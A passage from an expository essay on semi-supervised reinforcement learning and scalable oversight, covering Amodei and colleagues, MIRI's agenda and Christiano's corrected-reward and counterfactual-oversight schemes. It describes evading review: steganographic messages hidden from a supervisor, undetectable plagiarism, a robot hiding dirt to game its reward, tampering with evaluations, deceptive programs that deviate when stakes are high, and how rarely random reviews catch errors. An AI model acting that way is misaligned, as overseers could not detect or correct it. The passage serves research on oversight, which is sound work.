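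With active labelling, a researcher could train an agent until it rarely requests labels, then change the game so that the agent loses points when ships of a new colour explode. The researcher would record how soon the agent starts requesting labels again and how much reward it loses in the meantime. The change has to be visible, because if only the hidden reward changes, the agent can detect it only from a label. With random labelling at rate ε, the first label after the change comes after 1/ε episodes on average, or 100 episodes at a 1% label rate. An agent that had stopped requesting labels would never detect the change, which is another reason to keep some random reviews, as counterfactual oversight does.

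DeepMind (2017) ran a simpler test of how an agent behaves when its context changes. An agent learned to cross a small grid without touching lava, but when the researchers moved the lava, the agent went straight into it. That test measures whether old behaviour still works in a new situation. The semi-supervised version could also measure whether the agent recognises the situation as new and asks for help, which would often be enough to prevent the accident.

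The cleaning robot can illustrate the second question. Suppose it finds a box that is 90% likely to be rubbish. Binning rubbish is worth 1 point, binning somebody's property costs 20, and setting the box aside is worth 0. Binning the box has an expected reward of

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$$

so the robot should set it aside, and perhaps ask. A robot that acted on the single most likely answer would bin it. Because unlabelled episodes count towards the score, this recklessness would cost it points even when nobody told it so.

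*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises related problems in its section on safe exploration, which is about how an agent can try things out without causing serious harm. A robot that checks risky actions with a person has to judge which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Amodei and colleagues also observe that Atari games limit how bad an agent's mistakes can be. An average Atari score is therefore a poor measure of caution unless researchers add mistakes serious enough to matter.

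### Distant supervision and hierarchical agents

The paper's two other routes to scalable oversight also reduce the number of evaluations. In one of them, distant supervision, people provide information that covers many decisions at once. Amodei and colleagues give examples from language processing. A user might tell a program that sentences contain at least one noun on average, which describes a whole body of text without labeling any particular word. In a system called DeepDive, users write rules that each generate many weak labels.

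An office manager might similarly tell the cleaning robot that staff leave about two personal items on the floor each evening. If the robot had set nothing aside for a month, it could conclude that it was throwing away people's belongings. The statement takes seconds to make and covers thousands of decisions. But the robot could also match the statistic by saving two sweet wrappers a night, so it would still need a few exact reviews to learn which objects matter. This fits the paper's view that distant supervision could complement semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The statistic might also stop being true as the robot's behaviour changed, for instance if staff left more things on the floor because they trusted the robot not to throw them away.

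Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the number of decisions for which the agent needs the true reward. The top-level agent chooses only a few abstract actions that each cover a long stretch of time, such as "clear the kitchen". It delegates these to sub-agents, which may delegate further, down to the agents that move a robot's arm. Rare rewards can be enough for the top-level agent because it doesn't have to learn how to grip a cup. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "particularly promising", especially in combination with neural networks.

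They also saw that sub-agents may act against the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent may act against those of the people it works for. The top-level agent therefore has to oversee its sub-agents. For example, the artificial reward for clearing the kitchen is a proxy, and a sub-agent could earn it by moving the dirty plates into the hall.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning was easier to test than distant supervision or a hierarchy of agents. Researchers could study it by hiding rewards from agents that already worked. With the alternatives, they would have had to adapt distant supervision to agents, or get a hierarchy of agents to work reliably, before they could measure any saving in oversight. The paper praises both alternatives, but all the experiments it proposes for scalable oversight are on semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

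### The agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, published its own list of problems in machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes eight research topics and sets a demanding standard for solutions. A solution has to keep working for systems far more capable than those of the day, and it is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. One guarantee they had in mind was that a system "makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

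In the cart-pole experiment, a method passes if it learns nearly as quickly with 10% of the rewards as with all of them, even if it still fails occasionally. A cleaning robot that met this standard might still lose a few phones a year. The institute's standard would require it to lose none, because in other settings one mistake could be a catastrophe.

One of the eight topics, inductive ambiguity identification, shows the drawbacks of each standard. The problem is getting a system to recognise when its training examples don't settle the right answer, and to ask a person in those cases. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. A better system would have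 asked about an American tank on a sunny day.

Taylor and colleagues treat part of scalable oversight as a case of this problem, because an agent must recognise when it has too little data to determine the reward. They discuss a framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", in which a program keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Under certain conditions, it asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. But one of the hypotheses has to be correct from the start, and in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis. Researchers could still experiment on neural networks, but without this guarantee.

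The two groups described the difference in similar terms. Amodei and colleagues called the institute's earlier work more philosophical and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Taylor and colleagues called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* more concrete than their own agenda. Theirs spent less time on extending existing research programmes and more on surveying new directions. They also acknowledged a fair amount of overlap, partly because conversations with Christiano had inspired several of their topics, and considered both theoretical and applied work necessary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later cited both agendas among the sources of the "tractable and neglected problems" it built on.

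### Does a tractable problem leave out the hard part?

The institute's agenda also provides the basis for the most serious objection to starting with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. One of its topics, informed oversight, is how to supervise complex and possibly deceptive systems, even when feedback isn't scarce. Taylor and colleagues imagine a program that writes novels and could plagiarise an existing book, rewording it enough to defeat a text search. A reader comparing the two books would see the copying at once, but would first have to know which book to compare. This could happen even if the program were much less intelligent than the reader, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

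In the second example, a program that draws cats hides messages in the least significant bits of the image, which should be random. If it encrypts the messages with the recipient's public key, a supervisor without the private key can't tell them from random bits, even if the supervisor is more intelligent than the program. In both examples, people could review every output and still rate bad work highly. A perfect method for learning from few labels would learn the same errors from fewer labels.

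In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advises against assuming that progress in unsupervised learning, in which he includes semi-supervised learning, will make the control problem much easier. He would assume only that people can train systems to do well on tasks where they can provide feedback on performance. This advice is compatible with proposing semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a research problem, because experiments can show how much an agent gains from unlabelled episodes. It fits less well with his guess that a sophisticated learner would need very few labels under counterfactual oversight, because that guess depends on such progress.

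The reply to the objection is that work on the tractable problem would expose the hard part sooner. An agent that can't learn from rare but correct reviews is unlikely to learn from rare and mistaken ones, so researchers need to solve the easier problem in any case. Once they had, they could train agents on detailed human judgement and see where that judgement fails in practice. Until then, they would struggle to tell whether a failure came from too few reviews or from poor ones.

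This reply is convincing for the third stage of the experiments but not for the first two. The reward in cart-pole or Space Invaders is correct by definition, so experiments there can't reveal a fault in the reviewer. Researchers could introduce one deliberately, by having the labels ignore one way of losing points while the final score still counts it. This would show how far the fault spreads through the unlabelled episodes, but only for a fault the researchers already knew about.

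## What can an agent learn from episodes whose reward it never sees?

To act well, an agent has to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions and which results earn reward. Unlabelled episodes are as good as labelled ones for learning how the surroundings respond. A robot that pushes a door and sees it open has learned how the door works, even if it never sees a reward for that episode. But it can learn about reward from an unlabelled episode only indirectly, by observing something that accompanied high or low reward in labelled episodes.

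In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, a rule that gives the reward for every state and action, and must work out a good policy from what it has already recorded. They proved that a single period of exploration is enough for any number of reward functions supplied later. Exploring without a reward takes longer, because the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, however, the agent is never given the complete reward function and has to infer it from the labelled episodes.

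Amodei and colleagues list four families of methods for using the unlabelled episodes, with only a sentence or two on each. An agent can predict the missing rewards, improve its predictor with semi-supervised or active learning, estimate long-term value better, or fit a model of its environment.

### Six trips through a five-storey building

A robot starts on floor 2. It can take the stairs up or down one floor at a time, and floor 2 also has an unreliable lift. A trip ends when the robot reaches floor 1 or floor 5, or when it hits a time limit. The reward for each step depends only on the floor the robot reaches, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot sees its rewards only on the first trip.

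| Trip | Route | Rewards the robot sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stairs to 3, 4 and 5 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 and 3 | Lift to 4, stairs to 5 | None |
| 4 | Lift to 3, stairs to 4 and 5 | None |
| 5 | Lift to 4, then back and forth between 3 and 4 until the time limit | None |
| 6 | Stairs down to 1 | None |

The baseline algorithm uses only trip 1. It values going upstairs from floor 2 at 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and has no estimate for taking the lift or going down.

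A reward predictor trained on trip 1 learns that reaching floor 3 or 4 earns 0 and reaching floor 5 earns 10, so it can fill in the rewards for trips 2 to 5. Trips 2 and 3 come to 9 each, trip 4 to 8.1 and trip 5 to 0, which gives the lift trips an average of about 6.5. An agent that compared averages would keep using the stairs. That would be a mistake, since trip 5 earned nothing only because the robot dawdled after leaving the lift.

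If the reviewer gave trip 1 a single score, the predictor couldn't attribute it to a particular floor, so trips 2 and 3, which skipped floor 3, might be worth as much as trip 1 or nothing. Several labelled trips by different routes could resolve the ambiguity. Scoring every step avoids it but is more work. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used few such scores, or demonstrations of the task instead, and found that an imperfect reward predictor could still produce a useful policy.

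Existing algorithms made Amodei and colleagues hopeful about reward prediction, but these algorithms usually estimate the total future reward under the current policy, and that total changes whenever the policy does. A reward predictor can keep using old labels, because the reward for reaching floor 5 stays at 10 however the robot gets there.

Floor 1 is harder because the robot has never seen a reward there. A predictor that stores a separate number for each floor has no entry for floor 1. One that generalises by fitting a curve will produce a prediction, but it depends on the kind of curve. A straight line fitted to the three labels predicts about −12, while a quadratic through the same three points predicts 30.

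The prediction of 30 is the more dangerous, because the robot would act on it. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent trained on predicted rewards seeks out actions with high predictions, so it tends to favour those whose reward it overestimates. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem by training several predictors, subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their average prediction, and replacing any negative result with zero. If the line and the curve are the two predictors and the multiple is one, floor 1 gets 0 and the robot stays away. If the actual reward on floor 1 is 20, this caution makes the robot miss its best option.

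### Better predictors from the same few labels

The second family of methods gets more out of each label. Suppose the robot identifies floors from camera images. One labelled photograph of floor 5 may not be enough for it to recognise that floor at night. But the unlabelled trips contain many more photographs, and the robot can group those that seem to show the same place and apply the label to the whole group. This works as long as places that look alike give similar rewards, which is the usual cluster assumption of semi-supervised learning.

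With active learning, the robot could ask for the reward on floor 1. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives a general procedure for choosing such questions. The agent first explores without rewards. It then searches its records for the state and action on which two reward functions can differ most while nearly agreeing on every question chosen so far. It adds that case to its list and repeats the search. It asks a person whether each action was good or bad only after the list is complete. The line and the curve differ by more than 40 points on floor 1 and by less than 4 on each of the other three floors, so floor 1 is the obvious one to ask about.

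Kong and Yang proved that the number of questions needed depends on the length of an episode and the complexity of the reward function, but not on the complexity of the environment. This supports the 2016 hope that a few well-chosen labels could be enough. However, the proof assumes that the person's answers follow a pattern from a family of functions specified in advance, and that every answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. It isn't clear that anyone could specify such a family for a user's opinion of an office.

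### Value updates and models

The third family uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of whatever state comes next:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The expectation averages over possible next states. In a Bellman update, the agent calculates the right-hand side from its current estimates and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the result.

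An unlabelled step provides s′ but not r. Amodei and colleagues suggest using such steps to make Bellman updates more accurate, without explaining where r should come from. If the reward predictor supplies it, the calculation for the lift is simple. Floor 4 is worth 10, because floor 5 is one step away, and floor 3 is worth 9. The lift stopped at floor 4 on three trips out of four and at floor 3 on the other, so

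$$Q(2,\text{lift})=0.75\times(0+0.9\times10)+0.25\times(0+0.9\times9)\approx8.8$$

This is higher than the 8.1 for the stairs, so the robot switches to the lift, even though it has never seen a reward on a lift trip. Trip 5 now counts in the lift's favour, because the update uses it only as evidence of where the lift stops.

The simplest alternative to a predictor is to give every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward. Yu and colleagues found that this often works well for agents that learn from fixed records. If the lowest reward in the building is 0, the step from floor 4 to floor 5 has one label of 10 and three zeros, which average 2.5. The values of the lift and the stairs both fall to a quarter, so the lift still has the higher value. Yu and colleagues' analysis shows that the false zeros do no extra harm when the labelled and unlabelled steps have the same distribution. They expected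 the method to fail when the labelled records showed only mediocre behaviour and the unlabelled ones were no better.

Under active labelling, treating unseen rewards as zero can also make the agent ask too often. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated plant-watering robot that received a small penalty each time it asked to see its reward. The robot never stopped asking when it treated unseen rewards as zero, but soon stopped when it used a reward predictor instead.

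The fourth family fits a model of the environment. From the four lift trips, the robot estimates that the lift goes to floor 4 with probability 0.75, then plans by simulating trips and arrives at the same 8.8. A model has the advantage of keeping the robot's knowledge of the building separate from its knowledge of reward, so a new label can change the whole plan without another trip. If the robot learned that floor 1 gives a reward of 20, it could immediately plan to go there, because trip 6 showed that the stairs lead down to it.

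| Method | Up the stairs from floor 2 | Lift | Down the stairs from floor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled trip only | 8.1 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Predicted rewards, averaged over whole trips | 8.1 | 6.5 | No estimate |
| The same, after asking about floor 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | Known |
| Bellman updates with predicted rewards | 8.1 | 8.8 | No estimate |
| Model with predicted rewards | 8.1 | 8.8 | Destination known, value unknown |

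These estimates use a predictor with a separate entry for each floor. Better value estimates and a better model both correct what the robot expects from the lift, but it can learn the value of floor 1 only from a label or a substitute for one.

Hu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For labelled and unlabelled records that cover the useful behaviour equally well, their limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one has roughly the form

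$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N_L+N_U}}+\frac{b}{\sqrt{N_L}}$$

where $N_L$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, and a and b depend on the problem. The first term comes from uncertainty about how the environment behaves and the second from uncertainty about the reward. If an agent with 100 labelled steps gets another 9,900 without labels, the first term shrinks to a tenth of its size and the second stays the same. This can still be a large improvement, because a grows faster than b as distant consequences become more important.

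The proof assumes that the agent already knows which features of a situation determine its reward and only has to learn how much each one matters. In practice, an agent starting from camera images also has to discover the features, and unlabelled episodes may help it do so.

### From a detailed review to a look at the floor

Suppose a bell rang when the robot reached floor 5 on trip 1, and again when it reached floor 1 on trip 6. The robot has some reason to think that floor 1 is also worth 10 points, in which case going downstairs would be better than taking the lift. The bell is a proxy for reward, so the robot can learn something about reward from trip 6. But the evidence is weak, because "the bell means 10 points" and "floor 5 means 10 points" fit the one labelled trip equally well. To tell which rule is right, the robot needs a label from a trip on which they disagree.

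The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* learns proxies for its true reward, a detailed review, in stages. After some rounds it receives a review and also asks the user "is the room clean?", so it can learn how well the answer predicts the review. The question takes seconds, so the robot can then ask it after many rounds that nobody reviews. This gives it enough answers to learn how well visible dirt predicts the user's answer, and it can look for dirt without troubling anyone. Because the robot learns how dirt relates to the answer almost entirely from rounds without a true reward, a very small number of reviews could be enough to train it.

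Errors can add up. If the user's answer matches the reviewer's verdict on 90% of rounds, and the look of the floor matches the user's answer on 90%, then the look of the floor could match the verdict on 80% to 100% of rounds. The robot needs more reviews to narrow this range.

An average also doesn't show when a proxy fails. Suppose the robot has 40 reviews. On 30 of those evenings, nobody had left belongings on the floor. The reviewer was satisfied after 24 of the 25 rounds that ended with a clean floor, and after none of the 5 that didn't. On the other 10 evenings, there were belongings on the floor. Eight of those rounds ended with a clean floor, but the reviewer was satisfied with only 4 of them, because in the other 4 the robot had thrown some of the belongings away. A clean floor is therefore good evidence that the reviewer was satisfied if there was only rubbish to pick up, but if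 there were belongings too, the reviewer was satisfied only half the time. Amodei and colleagues wanted the agent to learn this kind of condition along with the proxy. The robot could then rely on the clean floor when nobody had left belongings there, and ask the reviewer when somebody had.

An agent can learn the exceptions to a rule only if they appear in episodes whose reward it sees. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with their plant-watering robot, letting it see its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water the plants there, which was always correct, and did almost equally well in the right half. They then added cacti to the right half, where watering one incurred a penalty that the robot couldn't see. The robot's observations distinguished the cacti from the other plants, but it watered them at a similar rate.

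Medical records present a similar problem outside robotics. In *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sonabend-W and Laha (2020) tried to learn which sequences of treatments work best for which patients. Extracting the true outcome from clinical notes often takes a lot of work, so they combined a small set of records containing true outcomes with a large set containing only surrogates. They report that their method is at least as efficient as using the labelled records alone, and remains safe even if the model that fills in the missing outcomes is wrong. A robot that judges its work by looking at the floor instead of by reviews lacks this protection unless it still gets some reviews.

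### Reading the score on the screen

The score display in the Atari experiments is a nearly perfect proxy for the reward, because the reward at each step is the increase in the score. In a labelled episode, the agent might see the display change from 340 to 350 and receive a reward of 10. Unlabelled episodes may also help it learn to read the display, since they contain thousands of pictures of the same ten digits changing in a regular order.

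Even this proxy is reliable only under certain conditions. If all the labelled episodes ended with scores below 1,000, the agent has never seen a fourth digit appear and might interpret a change from 990 to 1,000 as a heavy loss. If the display resets to zero when a new game starts, the displayed score falls but the agent loses no reward. Labelling a few of these moments would correct the mistakes, but randomly chosen labels could easily miss them. The proxy also works only if the agent cannot alter the display.

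### When nothing the agent observes is related to the reward

Unlabelled episodes can't help an agent learn about a part of the reward that is unrelated to anything it observes. Suppose the cleaning robot has two floor polishes, and one slowly damages the wood in a way that only a detailed review reveals. If the robot uses each polish on half of its 10,000 rounds and people review 100 at random, it has about 50 reviews of each to compare. The other 9,900 rounds add nothing to the comparison, so the robot learns which polish is harmful no faster than the baseline does. If the damage later shows up as scratches that the robot can see, the unreviewed rounds become useful, provided that scratched floors get low scores in a few reviews.

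If some rewards can never be observed, the problem can become unsolvable. Following Parisi and colleagues, Mohammedalamen and Bowling use this term when no policy is best for every reward function that fits what the agent could observe. The building problem would be unsolvable if nobody could ever label floor 1, since the lift would be the best choice if the reward there were 5, but the stairs down would be better if it were 20. If the robot knew that the reward there was at most 8, it would choose the lift without needing the label. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent that can either take some gold bars or choose an action whose result it can never observe, which leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. The agent assumes the worst and takes the gold.

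The room with half its rewards hidden was also formally unsolvable, yet the robot did well there until cacti were added. An agent can therefore succeed in an "unsolvable" environment, but it has no guarantee of doing so. The 2016 proposal avoids this problem in principle because people could review any episode, though the agent may need many labels to learn about a part of the reward that has no proxy.

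An agent can also learn less from unlabelled decisions in Christiano's counterfactual oversight, where each decision is an episode one action long. There are no later rewards to add up, so a Bellman update only predicts the reviewer's rating. A model of the world can still help if the rating depends on facts the agent can learn without asking, such as whether somebody is about to freeze the asset a trading system wants to buy. It helps less with a phone deciding whether to interrupt a call, because asking may be the only way to learn the owner's opinion of the interruption. Christiano's guess that a sophisticated learner would need very few labels is therefore more plausible for the trading system than for the phone.

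## How rarely can the true reward be given?

Each evaluation takes time or money, which limits how many an agent's builders can provide. But if they evaluate the agent too rarely, it learns slowly and can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. The 2016 proposal is practical only if they can evaluate the agent often enough to avoid these problems.

### The highest affordable rate

Suppose that an episode costs c to run and C to evaluate. At label rate ε, the average cost per episode is c + εC. In ALBA, where a person helped by the previous agent evaluates the next one, Christiano's rule is that the affordable label rate is roughly the cost of running the learner divided by the cost of an evaluation:

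$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{c}{C}$$

At this rate the builders spend as much on evaluations as on running the agent, which doubles the total cost. If an evaluation takes 5,000 runs of an agent about as expensive as the learner, the affordable rate is one label per 5,000 runs, or 0.02%. If the evaluation also takes an hour of someone's time at $40, and each run costs a tenth of a cent, the evaluation costs $45 in total and the affordable rate falls to about 0.002%. This is close to the 0.001% in Christiano's trading system example.

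In *AI control on the cheap*, an earlier post that Arbital reproduces, Christiano wrote that he suspected society could cope if aligned AI was 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive. The rule allows the cost to double, and limiting the increase to 10% would require a label rate ten times lower.

Christiano suggests in his May 2016 essay weighing labels against training time with the measure N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of labelled episodes. Each label therefore counts as much as a thousand episodes. The table applies this measure to the earlier example of an algorithm that needs 1,000 fully labelled episodes. The figures for the last three agents are invented.

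| Agent | N | F | N + 1000F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, every episode labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Baseline that discards unlabelled episodes, 10% labelled | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Semi-supervised agent, 10% labelled | 1,100 | 110 | 111,100 |
| Semi-supervised agent, 1% labelled | 2,000 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Semi-supervised agent, 0.1% labelled | 10,000 | 10 | 20,000 |

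On this measure, the baseline does worse than labelling every episode, because it uses as many labels and wastes 9,000 episodes. An agent can do better than labelling every episode only if it needs fewer labels in total.

Under this measure, reducing the label rate eventually stops being worthwhile. At a label rate of ε, an episode counts as 1 + 1000ε on average, which is 11 at 1% and 6 at 0.5%. Halving the rate from 1% therefore lowers the total unless the agent needs at least 83% more episodes. At 0.01%, the average is only 1.1, and halving the rate reduces it by less than 5%.

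The factor of 1,000 suits a simulated game better than a cleaning robot. If a robot's evening round costs $5 and a three-hour review costs $60, a label costs as much as 12 episodes. The agent with 1% of its episodes labelled then scores 2,240, and the one with 0.1% scores 10,120. Lower scores are better, so the higher label rate is much better here.

### Correcting a cheap reward

Christiano's simplest method for learning from few labels gives the agent an easily measured reward R in every trial, such as how much money it earned, and occasionally corrects that reward. The true reward here is the overseer's approval, A. On a randomly chosen fraction ε of trials, the overseer works out A, and the agent receives an extra (A − R)/ε.

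If Z is 1 when the overseer evaluates the trial and 0 otherwise, the agent's reward is

$$\hat r = R+\frac{Z}{\varepsilon}(A-R)$$

Z has an average of ε, provided that the random choice doesn't depend on what the agent did. The average reward for a given action is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]=R+\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}(A-R)=A$$

so the agent is paid the overseer's approval on average, however bad the cheap reward is. Suppose that a cleaning round earns R = 0.9 for a clean-looking floor but deserves A = 0.8, and that ε is 0.01. In 99 rounds out of 100 the robot gets 0.9. In the other it gets 0.9 + (−0.1)/0.01, or −9.1. The average over the hundred is 0.8.

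The price of this correction is noise. The variance of Z is ε(1 − ε), so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{(A-R)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=(A-R)^2\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.01 and a typical proxy error of 0.1, the variance is 0.01 × 99, or about 1. Without a proxy, R is always 0, and if the average of A² is 0.5 the variance is about 50. Bringing the standard error of the average reward down to 0.05 takes about 400 trials with the proxy, four of them labelled, and about 20,000 trials without it, 200 of them labelled.

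These figures assume that the proxy error stays at 0.1, but training changes the policy and can make the error larger. Suppose the robot discovers that it can push all the dirt under a rug, which gives R = 1 and A = 0. On average, it then receives a reward of 1 in 99 of every 100 rounds and −99 in the other. The mean reward is still 0, equal to A, but the variance has risen from about 1 to 99. The chance that nobody evaluates any of the first hundred of these rounds is 37%, and until someone does, every round teaches the robot to keep hiding dirt.

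Christiano's correction could lose its main advantage when added to an existing training program, because engineers often limit extreme rewards to keep training stable. If the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the reviewed round gives −1 instead of −99, and the average reward for hiding dirt rises from 0 to 0.98.

The correction also has to be based on the real evaluation, because if the agent can tamper with A, the scheme will reward it for doing so.

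### How small the predictor's error lets ε be

Christiano suggests training a model, A′, to predict A from everything available, including R. The agent receives A′ in every trial and an extra (A − A′)/ε in the labelled ones, so the noise falls as A′ predicts A better. The evaluator in *Efficient feedback* could serve as this model. Training it requires learning what people approve of, and Christiano says the difficulty of that is unrelated to the difficulty of the underlying task.

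He adds that ε can be "basically the RMSE of our predictor". RMSE is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of an error that gives large ones extra weight. If it is σ, the average variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

and setting ε = σ gives σ(1 − σ), which is never more than 0.25. With an error of 0.1 and a label rate of 10%, the variance is 0.09. With an error of 0.01 and a rate of 1%, it is about 0.01. The remark is correct if approval is on a scale of about 0 to 1. On a scale of 0 to 100 the same error could be 10, which can't be a fraction of trials.

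If variance were the only concern, anyone willing to accept a variance of 1 could use a much lower label rate of about σ², which is 1% when the error σ is 0.1. The advantage of Christiano's higher rate of σ is that it keeps a typical correction at σ/σ = 1, about the size of an ordinary reward. At the lower rate, a typical correction is σ/σ² = 10.

A predictor's RMSE doesn't show whether its errors are frequent and small or rare and large. An RMSE of 0.1 could mean that every prediction is off by 0.1, or that 99% of them are perfect and the rest are off by 1. The average variance is the same in both cases. At a 10% label rate, however, the second predictor produces a correction of 10 in only one trial in a thousand, so an agent could go a long time without learning about those failures.

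The average is correct only if A′ makes its prediction before it learns from that trial's label. If A′ has already been trained on the labels used to calculate corrections, the differences between its predictions and those labels look too small, and some of its bias remains in the reward. Christiano's procedure avoids this if each prediction comes first, but a program that reuses old labels would need to set some aside for calculating corrections.

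The other way to reduce σ is to learn more from data without labels. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Huang, 2025) studies a related task, in which nearly every reward is zero. Its method uses semi-supervised learning and altered copies of the data to learn from steps with zero reward as well as the few with a non-zero reward, and adds the resulting estimates to the agent's reward. A method like this could help train A′. It lacks Christiano's second step, in which human labels correct the model's scores, so it has no equivalent safeguard against errors in its estimates.

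### A ladder of labels

The corrected reward uses two signals, one easy to obtain and one hard, but there are often several in between. In *Semi-supervised learning from side information*, Christiano describes a series of labels that are increasingly hard to obtain. The cleaning robot's signals form such a series, from the look of the floor, which takes no effort to obtain, to the user's answer to a ten-second question, to the three-hour review.

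The same correction works on each rung. Suppose that the look of the floor differs from the user's answer by 0.3 on average (as an RMSE), that the answer differs from the review by 0.1, and that the two errors are unrelated. The robot always gets the reward for the floor. On 10% of rounds somebody corrects it towards the answer, and on a separately chosen 1% somebody corrects the answer towards the review. The variance is

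$$0.3^2\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}=0.81+0.99=1.8$$

Going straight from the floor to a review on 1% of rounds gives a variance of 9.9. Adding the middle rung reduces the variance to 1.8 and takes about one extra second of the user's time per round. Without it, people would have to review 5.3% of rounds to reach the same variance, which would take an average of over nine minutes per round instead of less than two.

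Christiano claims that extra signals can only help. This is true of an ideal learner that treats each signal as evidence about the true reward, because it can ignore useless signals. But getting the signals must take few enough resources to be worthwhile, and the learner must know how much to trust what it has seen, which is hard when labels are scarce.

Suppose the robot has 40 reviews, half good and half bad, and records 1,000 signals unrelated to the quality of its work, such as the time each lift arrived. If each signal is like a coin toss, about eight of them will match the reviews at least 28 times out of 40 by chance. An ideal learner would allow for such coincidences, but an ordinary one may treat these eight signals as useful proxies.

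The claim also assumes that collecting a signal doesn't change the work. If users grow tired of the ten-second question and start answering "yes" to everything, their answers will predict the reviews less well. The corrected reward would still be right on average, but it would be noisier because the corrections from the reviews would be larger. The problem is more serious if the agent can influence a signal, because it may do so to increase its reward.

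### Failures too rare to review

So far the lower limit on ε has come from noise, which a better predictor can reduce. Christiano expected a sophisticated agent to need very few labels. He wrote that the technical lower bounds come from wanting to handle adversarial errors, which occur at the worst possible moments.

He explained the problem in February 2016, in *Handling adversarial errors*. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a program won't make more than, say, ten mistakes before it learns. But this guarantee counts only mistakes for which the program gets a bad score. If people review 1% of decisions at random, each scored mistake comes after an average of 99 bad decisions that nobody reviewed, so ten scored mistakes can mean a thousand bad decisions.

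At a review rate of ε, the chance that people review at least one of n bad decisions is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

| Review rate | Average number of bad decisions up to the first review | Chance of reviewing at least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 100 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 1% |

With the coin from the trading example, a system can make 1,000 bad purchases and have about a 99% chance that nobody reviews any of them. It would have to make about 300,000 before the chance of someone catching at least one reached 95%. A predictor doesn't improve these figures if it makes the same mistake as the agent, because the agent then receives a good reward until a reviewer catches the mistake.

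Sharing a reviewer among machines lowers the rate further. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests that one person could oversee thousands of machines and carefully review only a few decisions a day. This would also keep the reviewer in practice, since somebody who stepped in once a century might forget what to do. But a thousand machines each making one decision a second would make 86.4 million a day. With three reviews a day, about 29 million bad decisions would be made, on average, before one was reviewed. The damage would depend on what the machines were deciding.

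The reviews also have to continue after training. *AI control on the cheap* argues that oversight adds nothing to the cost of normal operation, because its only purpose is to gather training data. *Handling adversarial errors* points out that builders who train a system for a month and then release a fixed version have no guarantee, since it may repeat the same error indefinitely. These claims are true of different systems. An agent that has to stay correctable needs continued reviews, although at a rate of 0.001% their cost could be small.

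Random checking is especially weak when one small error can make the whole answer wrong. In Christiano's example, a person asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000 and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The person then picks one half, divides it again, and continues until the AI makes a claim about a single number, which is easy to check by hand.

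If the AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime but is right about every other number, its overall answer is wrong even though all its answers are consistent. The person discovers the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which happens once in 8,000 attempts, so thousands of wrong answers can seem to pass a careful check.

Christiano considered some reasons why errors might be adversarial, and warned his readers that these reasons were strange. One is that a search for programs that do well in training could find a program that does well only to survive the search, and that might behave differently when the stakes were high. If training continues, each deviation that a reviewer sees counts against this program and in favour of one that simply does the task. This limits the number of reviewed deviations. Dividing that limit by the review rate gives a limit on the expected total,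 but this helps little if the first deviation is a catastrophe.

### Choosing what to review

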